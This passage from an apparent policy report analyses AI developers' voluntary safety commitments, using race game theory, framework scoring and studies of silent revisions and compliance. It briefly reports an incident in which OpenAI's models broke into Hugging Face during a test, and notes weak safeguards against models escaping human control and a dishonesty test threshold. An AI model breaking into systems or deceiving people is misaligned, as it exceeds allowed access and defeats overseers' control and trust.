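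With the penalty, A does best by doing whatever B does. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is now stable for both companies to keep the promise or for both to break it, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If A believes that B will keep its promise with probability p, A expects to earn 300p by keeping its own and 250p + 50(1 − p) by breaking it. Keeping it is better when p is above one half.

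If the expected penalty were $120 million, p would have to be above 0.8. Below $100 million, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Above $200 million, each company keeps its promise whatever it thinks the other will do. The penalty A needs to face is therefore twice as large if it is sure B will break its promise ($200 million) as it is if A is sure B will keep it ($100 million). SB 53's $1 million would make no difference to this game. The $150 million in the table could come from a $600 million fine that a company had a one-in-four chance of having to pay.

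Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation is more likely if both companies earn more when both keep the promise (300), if a company loses less by being the only one to keep it (0), if it gains less by being the only one to break it (400), and if both do worse when both break it (200). Fines and liability reduce the gains from breaking a promise, and customers who pay more for safe products raise the rewards for keeping one.

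Developers release models repeatedly, which should encourage them to keep their promises, because a company that breaks its word today can expect its rivals to respond in kind. But rivals can only respond to a breach they notice. Askell and colleagues point out that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, that a company can fall short without meaning to, and that an unclear agreement has no definite line between keeping it and breaking it. Trust and distrust can also each reinforce themselves, so one suspected breach may lead to several real ones.

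### How much safety a race leaves

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1 instead of simply keeping or breaking a promise. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

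A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in those cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

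s = μ/(en)

and if μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose full safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, the risk disappears, because neither gains enough from beating the other to justify the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. OpenAI made a similar promise in a 2018 statement that Askell and colleagues quote, saying it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

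Less intuitively, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everybody knows everybody's. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes large risks to stay in front. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, it can be safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own.

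The information in the model is about capability, not safeguards, so this is not a general argument against publishing test results. Askell and colleagues expect openness about a company's intentions and actions to help, because a company that can show it is being careful gives its rivals a reason to be careful too. A system card usually covers both capability and safeguards.

The model leaves out regulators and customers, and it assumes the race ends when somebody wins. Askell and colleagues think AI development may turn out to be a race without a finish, in which companies only try to stay ahead. In such a race, a developer that loses a month to safety tests may be able to catch up later. Companies are still under pressure to cut corners, but less is at stake at any one moment than in a race with a single prize.

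### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, allows it to lower the safeguards it requires of itself for a dangerous capability if a competitor releases a model with a high or critical level of that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

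Under the clause, a company loses less by being the only one to keep its promise, which is one of the five factors that favour cooperation. The clause may have made OpenAI willing to promise more than it otherwise would have. Competitors can also see from it that carelessness may not give them a lasting advantage.

The clause letting OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a competitor is a weak threat, because much of the resulting harm would fall on strangers and not on the careless competitor. The requirement to judge the overall risk is also less strict than it looks. Once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may seem to add little risk, and a third developer could then make the same argument. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but the framework does not specify by how much. If every developer adopted this clause, safeguards across the industry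 could settle just above those of the least careful developer.

In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, also considers the baseline risk from models that other developers have already deployed when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires a public announcement if OpenAI invokes the clause, but not when the group considers this baseline risk. OpenAI could therefore give some weight to competitors' conduct without saying that it had lowered its requirements.

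OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). The framework still applied on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. But the company had said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). By the end of September it was also working on a framework for its new training safeguards (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Those texts will determine whether the clause remains.

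OpenAI left the exception for careless competitors out of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document it wrote for regulators to set out how it complies with SB 53 and the European code of practice. In that document, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. The difference may be small in practice, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

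In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI did not act as the clause might lead one to expect. OpenAI says it made choices such as its September pause in training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company caught in the prisoner's dilemma above would have kept training.

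OpenAI may instead have paused out of self-interest, because continuing had become riskier for the company than pausing. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had put it under the scrutiny of journalists and officials, which raised both the chance that another incident would be detected and the damage it would likely do. A pause by a company that was not under such scrutiny would be better evidence of restraint.

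### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

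The second row of the table shows the case for the change. A developer that stops alone loses its position, and the public may gain little, because less careful companies keep building similar models. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure also gives outsiders false comfort, so stating the condition in advance is more honest.

However, the new condition removes the promise when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. In a stag hunt, a company has a reason to stop if it knows its rival will stop, and the condition gives Anthropic's rivals less reason to expect that Anthropic will. The argument about honesty is a good reason to tell people that a promise is weak, but it does not make the promise stronger. Anthropic also changed the text on its own authority, which shows how little an unconditional promise binds a company when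 nobody else can enforce it.

Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily at least once. In a statement reported in TechCrunch's coverage of OpenAI's latest proposals, it said it had delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and had decided to do so independently of any security incident. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

### Slowing down together

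If no developer wants to stop alone, they could agree to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted coordination within the industry and between countries, and outside evaluators working within the companies. Altman said he agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

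By 1 December Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of development. A few hours after he did so, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published proposals for common standards. They want to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to let developers raise the limits as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. People Matters reports that, according to OpenAI, developers would not fall behind for being careful if they all had common standards. In terms of the table, the aim is to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where everyone can keep the promise without losing out.

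An agreement like this needs a measure that all the companies trust. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers' scores are hard to compare, and that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code.

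A company that joined could not yet tell whether the others were keeping to the limits, and that kind of doubt makes a stag hunt fail. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The published scores might even speed up the race, if Armstrong and colleagues are right about how competitors react when they learn how close they are to one another.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors. Askell and colleagues distinguish between competing on safety and competing on research. Companies that agree on a minimum level of safety can still compete to build better products. An agreement on common tests or on protecting model weights would fit fairly well as a safety minimum. An agreement on how fast to train models, or when to release them, looks more like a joint limit on production, which regulators usually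 distrust.

In the United States, companies may not be able to defend an agreement under antitrust law by saying that it protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, even though it argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Legislation would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal among themselves. It would also bind developers that never wanted a deal. Companies have asked for rules on these grounds before. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which in 2018 called for regulation requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition.

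### Chemicals, nuclear power and medicine

Other industries have a longer record of policing themselves. The American chemical industry does this through a programme called Responsible Care. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO inspects power stations and spreads good practice among them.

Askell and colleagues report that INPO has a better reputation than Responsible Care. They suggest this may be because INPO has an agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. Responsible Care has no such agreement. They also cite a 2000 study of Responsible Care by Andrew King and Michael Lenox on the difficulty of self-regulation and the possible need for sanctions. In the condition at the start of this section,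 a programme without sanctions relies entirely on L, and a member whose conduct nobody checks can benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its standards.

The nuclear example is encouraging, but the operators had an easier task than AI developers. Most were local monopolies when they set up INPO, so they had little to gain by overtaking each other. They also had a lot to lose from each other's mistakes, since another serious accident could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. AI developers have some stake in each other's safety too, because one company's incident brings scrutiny to all of them, but they compete directly for the same customers.

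Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which compete fiercely to be first, have not raced to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have made it expensive for them to sell unsafe products. Safety therefore cannot fall as far as it otherwise could. Rules for medical devices show how this works for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, using Bovens's conditions for accountability among other criteria. It rates the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, as strong on accountability. Manufacturers must show the FDA evidence before they sell a device, and the FDA can order recalls or withdraw permission to sell.

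Rost considers the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest design of the six. He acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, and his sample cannot show whether weak institutions or more capable systems are to blame. The FDA also has easier products to judge. By early 2025 it had authorised over 1,250 AI-enabled devices. None used generative AI, and most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could still assess. But a regulator that can keep a product off the market does not have to work out how large a fine should be, which is a large advantage when the companies are this rich.

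### Rewards, and developers who stay out

Governments and customers can also reward companies that keep their promises. With the $150 million penalty in the table, A needs another $50 million at stake before it will keep its promise regardless of what B does. A government could create that incentive by buying only from developers that pass an independent check, provided the contracts brought A more than $50 million in profit. Losing the contracts would work much like a fine, but with the advantage that the company would have to prove it qualifies, rather than a regulator having to prove it broke a rule.

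Lighter supervision is another possible reward, and OpenAI's 2025 letter to California asked for something like it. It saves a company money and costs the government nothing directly, but it can lower the chance of detecting a broken promise. If that chance falls from one in four to one in ten, the expected value of a $600 million fine drops from $150 million to $60 million, and the companies in the table are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A government can avoid this by cutting duplicate paperwork while leaving inspections and outside tests in place. The government also has to reward what companies do, because a benefit for merely signing would attract companies that don't intend to change.

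Some developers will stay outside any voluntary agreement. They may think the risks are exaggerated, or hope to profit while others hold back, and Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate if one country's rules become too strict. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the second team. An agreement among the leading developers could therefore survive while the outsiders were far behind, but it would be harder to sustain as they caught up. Under clauses like OpenAI's, one careless release by an outsider could also give a member a reason to lower its own safeguards.

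A government can refuse to buy a model that has not been checked for safety, and a cloud provider can refuse to run it, even if the developer never promised anything. These conditions have far less effect on a developer that publishes its weights for free and does not need the contracts.

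## What makes a promise checkable

Even a large penalty has little effect if nobody can prove that a company broke its promise. Vague wording makes this difficult to prove, no matter how much outsiders can see of what the company does. For example, OpenAI has not publicly defined its "extremely high bar" for release, so nobody outside the company can show that a model fell below it.

### The parts of a commitment

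To check a promise, an outsider needs answers to six questions:

- Who has to act?
- What triggers the duty, and for which models?
- What exactly must the company do?
- By when?
- What evidence will show that the company has done it?
- What happens if the company fails?

In Seoul, companies promised to stop if no safeguard could keep a model's risk below a threshold. The promise is clear about who must act and what they must do, but it leaves the trigger to each company's judgement and states no consequence for a company that carries on regardless.

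A promise's verb also affects whether it can be checked. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) sorts the verbs in safety frameworks into four grades, from strongest to weakest: "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain descriptions of what the company does; "intend to" and "aim to"; "may" and "consider"; and "recommend". A company that says it "may" notify the police of a threat does not break its promise if it does not notify them.

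Even the words that introduce a list can change what a developer must do. Zhu follows a convention of legal drafting under which "including" guarantees every item after it, whereas "for example" only illustrates. A developer that promises to test for dangers "including cyberattacks" breaks its promise if it skips the cyber tests, but it could skip them if it had promised to test for dangers "for example cyberattacks".

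### If-then commitments

Safety frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives their basic form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare Y.

People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on a promise like this. Someone who expects these models soon gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away expects the promise to require little more than some testing.

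Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Unless a developer can reliably stop determined users from getting this advice and terrorists from getting the weights, it should not deploy or even keep the model.

The hard part is finding out whether a model has reached the threshold. Ideally, researchers would give the model and basic equipment to determined people without expertise, and see whether they built a weapon more often than a similar group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so developers use substitutes. They can give people similar but harmless laboratory tasks, or have a human expert play a future model to find out where advice helps most. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

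These questions are easier than helping someone build a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but one that does well might be. Once a model passes the easy tests, the developer has to run more expensive ones or act as if the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with safeguards becoming compulsory when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near.

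Test results can also understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may perform poorly because testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or perform well because it memorised similar questions during training. Outsiders therefore need to know how hard the testers tried, as well as the score.

The "then" half needs its own test. In one approach that the Carnegie Endowment paper describes, a red team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get past the safeguards and approves them only if it can't. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, defined thresholds and listed possible safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards went with which threshold. An outsider who learned that a model had crossed a threshold could not have worked out what DeepMind had promised to do about it.

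### Scope clauses

A scope clause determines which models a promise covers, and a narrow one can make the promise cover very little. In the July 2023 version of the White House commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS (2023), an American think tank, pointed out this clause within days.

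The clause affects five of the eight promises: testing, protecting weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, and publishing reports. A developer that always stayed slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models that none of these five promises covered.

In September the White House announced that eight more companies had signed voluntary commitments (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). The September text covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

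Suppose models had a single score for overall power, the best model on the market scored 100, and a company's own best scored 80. If the company then released a model that scored 95, the July text would not cover it, but the September text would.

The September clause is better, but it still has a gap because it compares a new model with the best one the company has produced, whether or not that model was released. Read literally, it lets a company train a very powerful model, keep it for internal use, and release a slightly weaker version that the promises don't cover. Neither text includes a way to measure overall power, and a model can be weaker overall but more dangerous in one field, such as biology.

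The word "current" is also ambiguous. The July text's examples of the frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promises would soon have applied to most large new models. If it means the day of each release, they apply only to models more powerful than any already released.

Meta narrowed the scope of its framework in early 2025 without changing the version number. According to Zhu, version 1.1 originally covered models that match or exceed the abilities of frontier models. By 28 March, Meta had replaced the file with one that omitted the words "match or", so it covered only models that exceed those abilities. Anyone who had downloaded version 1.1 in February and later checked only the version number would have missed the change.

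### Rewriting a vague clause

Under the first White House commitment, companies promise to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that draws on independent experts. The promise covers "all major public releases" of models in scope. A company could argue that it had kept this promise by writing a testing plan and consulting two professors.

To make the clause checkable, the company should first name the person responsible, so that somebody has to answer for a failure. It should then replace "major" and "within scope" with a rule that an outsider can apply, such as a fraction of the computing power it used to train its largest model. The duty should be to carry out tests of a stated length, not to develop a regime. The company also needs a date by which the testing must be complete, results that others can read, and a score that stops the release. With these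 changes, and with numbers chosen only for illustration, the clause could read:

> Before the company releases a model to customers or the public, its head of safety will give two outside teams at least 20 working days to test it. This applies to any model trained with at least a quarter of the computing power used for the company's largest model. Testing will end at least ten working days before release. Each team will write 200 requests for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons or cyberattacks, and a marking scheme for the answers. If the model gives harmful help with more than two of either team's requests, the company will not release it until it has improved the safeguards and the model has passed a new test. On the day of release the company will publish both teams' results, and the teams may publish their own reports without its approval. If the company misses any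 of these steps, it will announce this within 48 hours and withdraw the model until it has completed them.

A journalist could check most of this from public documents and a call to the testers. The original clause covers more kinds of harm, including discrimination, and a company would need to write similar tests for those.

The new version may still be a bad promise. Two failures in 200 could be far too many where biological weapons are concerned, and 20 days could be too short. But critics can now dispute the numbers and check whether the company kept to them.

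The clause still applies only on release, so it would not have covered the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Covering internal use requires an earlier trigger. Anthropic's framework once required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than before, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of further improvements to it. Naver, a South Korean developer, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Both companies have since replaced these triggers.

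### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much companies' safety frameworks commit them to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at or with SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

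The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. Scores run from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores.

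Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not making promises that at least one competitor has already made.

Risk analysis was the weakest area, with a median of 17% and a best-practice score of 39%. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state the highest risk they would accept as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage, but none did. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be for it to hold back a model. Companies often set capability thresholds with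 terms like "meaningful uplift" without explaining what "meaningful" meant.

The "then" half of the commitments was no more precise. No company gave a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to bypass them may succeed. For models that might escape human control, most companies described planned research rather than safeguards, and the median score was 6%. Hardly any company had a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

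The scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behave or whether their thresholds are sensible, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes a lot. The choice of evidence makes a large difference. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at conduct and research, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

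### What changes between versions

When companies revise their frameworks, they can make a checkable promise vague again. The examples below come from Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute.

| Framework | Earlier promise | Later promise | How the company described the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
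| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Not among the twelve changes it listed |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | It stated the change plainly |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" |
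| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK | Acceptance criteria without a number | It published no description |

The DeepMind threshold concerns models that speed up AI research itself. The "2x" was only an example, so DeepMind could perhaps have argued for a different figure, but outsiders could use it and the dates to work out roughly what to measure. The revision also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". A model able to speed up research this much would have crossed the old threshold, but it crosses the new one only after it has done so, which is late for a warning.

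Stelling and colleagues found similar changes. DeepMind had promised that it *would* update its safety cases (its arguments that a model is safe), but later wrote that it *may* do so "if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

### Measuring silent revision

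Zhu wanted to know how many changes like these a reader could find from the companies' own descriptions. The study covered every public version Zhu could retrieve of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's changelog, announcement or marked-up text. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, looking for each old promise in the new text and then for new promises.

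A change counts as material if it affects a promise's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu classed a material change as announced if somebody who read only the company's description would learn that the specific promise had changed and in which direction. The change was partially announced if the description named only the kind of promise, and silent otherwise.

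The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's description fails to identify, and Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

In the table above, Meta announced its change, DeepMind and Microsoft partially announced theirs, and OpenAI did not announce its change. The four xAI pairs have no rate because xAI published no descriptions to compare with the text.

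The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate is therefore 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. For the partially announced changes, about a third of the total, the company named a topic but did not say what had changed.

Long explanations did little to prevent silent changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about moving from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its safety policy, in which it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. But of 86 material changes, 27 were silent and another 31 were only partially announced. One silent change removed a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that listed more individual changes tended to have lower rates of silent changes, although eight pairs of versions are too few to be sure.

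Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most of its revisions but not for that one. Zhu checked one redlined revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them.

### More weakening, less notice

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing promises. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the promise, removed it or moved it to another document. If a revision made a promise stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker. Without those mixed cases the figure is 70%.

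The 75% leaves out 173 promises that companies added, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all the changes. That is probably too generous, since a new promise may be trivial or may partly replace an old one. The balance also varies between revisions. When DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it strengthened ten promises and weakened six.

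Companies were less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. This difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs, though some of those contained only two or four strengthenings. It almost disappeared on the lenient measure, where the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to mention the topic whether they had weakened or strengthened a promise, but less likely to make clear that a promise had become weaker.

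Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may simply be proud of what they added. Zhu also has no comparable figures for other industries, so 64% might be normal for documents of this kind.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human to code the changes. Zhu also wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and knew the hypothesis. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks, although Anthropic's own framework was one of those studied. Two of these models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Agreement was much lower on whether a company had announced a change, and fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

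Most of that disagreement was about the line between announced and partially announced changes. As Zhu rechecked the coding, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate and the finding that weakenings predominated therefore seem fairly reliable. The exact lenient rate, and the gap between 70% and 52%, deserve more caution until other people have coded the same texts. Zhu has published the data and instructions they would need.

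### Room to learn

Companies have a good reason to revise their frameworks, because nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best. A threshold written in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong ability, and a company that had to keep it would waste effort it could put into a better test. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out different versions of these commitments before governments made any of them rules. Some of the weakenings Zhu counted are probably such corrections.

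Stelling and colleagues distinguish between using a framework to help a company learn and using it to let outsiders hold the company to account. Vague and changeable wording may suit learning, and they think current frameworks serve learning better than accountability. But lawmakers in California and Europe now rely on the same frameworks to hold companies to account.

A company may need to change a promise as it learns, but that doesn't justify leaving the change out of the changelog. A company that has found a better threshold can name the old one and explain what was wrong with it. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. California and Europe currently require developers to explain revisions, but not to provide such a list. The list would add little work, since a company must compare the two texts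 anyway to know what it is now promising.

A company could still leave a change off the list by deciding it was not material, or describe a weakening as a clarification. Publishing a redline as well would make this harder, because readers could see every edit and ask about those missing from the list. A redline alone is not enough, because it displays punctuation fixes and deleted promises with equal prominence.

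A list would show outsiders the earlier wording of a promise and the date it changed, although it would not stop a company from weakening the promise just before releasing a model that would have broken it. Anyone who judges a company only by its current framework will judge it against the weakened promises, and may conclude that it has kept its word.

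## How far the companies have kept their promises

Companies keep rewriting their safety frameworks, so a fair test of their record needs a promise whose wording has stayed the same. The White House commitments come close, since their text has not changed since September 2023 and they remained in place when the next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

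Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories: the fifteen from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the text of the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as having outsiders red-team the company's models. A company scored one on an indicator if, by 31 December 2024, it had itself published enough evidence to show that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

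OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). The companies did much better on some promises than on others.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Half the companies made no sound or image models and got full marks by default |
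| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five got the point for safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Two showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two showed that their tests covered every risk on the list |
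| Help with society's problems | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | No developer got all three points |

The last row has two figures because the paper scores Palantir in two ways. Palantir mostly builds products on other companies' models, so it has few weights of its own to protect. The figure is 17% in the abstract, where Palantir gets a zero, and 23% in the results, where it gets full marks by default. Either way, this is the lowest of the eight scores. The three indicators are secure storage of the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. Only Anthropic published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

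The overall average also varies between versions of the abstract, which give 52%, 53% or 54%. The results sections of both the full paper and the shorter conference version by Wang and colleagues give 53.3%. This is the best figure to use because it matches the individual scores, which add up to 256 of 480 possible points.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies never promised to publish what they were doing. They also have a good reason to keep some of it private, since details of how they guard their weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that every indicator for weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more without much danger.

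The points can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Companies without sound or image models also received 32 points by default for marking content, and Palantir received three by default for weights. Excluding these, the companies earned about half of the remaining points.

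The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership accounts for a little of this gap, because it could earn a company two of the 30 points for sharing information. The members are also mostly the largest developers, with more staff to test models and write about the tests.

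The study cannot establish whether the promises changed anything. Every company described its models' capabilities, for example, but companies do that anyway to sell them. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise on what they have done about each part of it.

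### Asking the companies

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) took the opposite approach and relied on what companies reported when asked. The Brennan Center is a policy institute at New York University. Its review covers a different promise, an accord that 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed in Munich in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in elections. One of the accord's eight commitments was to assess models for election risks, so it overlaps only partly with safe release.

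The signatories had three chances to report on their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, the accord's own website, and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% answered Warner, fewer than half reported on the website, and twelve of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Those that replied to Warner addressed only three quarters of the commitments on average. Companies may answer more readily when the person asking has some power over them, but Warner's letter also came first, when the accord was new.

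Some replies were specific. Google, for example, described a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. But X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without naming any particular measure. The Brennan Center did not verify any of the claims, so its ratings reflect only how fully companies reported.

The Brennan Center also asked White House signatories about those earlier promises, and one reply shows why a score of zero is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no point for outside red-teaming because they found no evidence of it. Four weeks after their cut-off date, Amazon (2025) told the Brennan Center that it had worked with other companies to develop red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nobody outside Amazon could tell from the email whether this work would have earned the point, since helping to design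 a test is different from letting an outsider run one.

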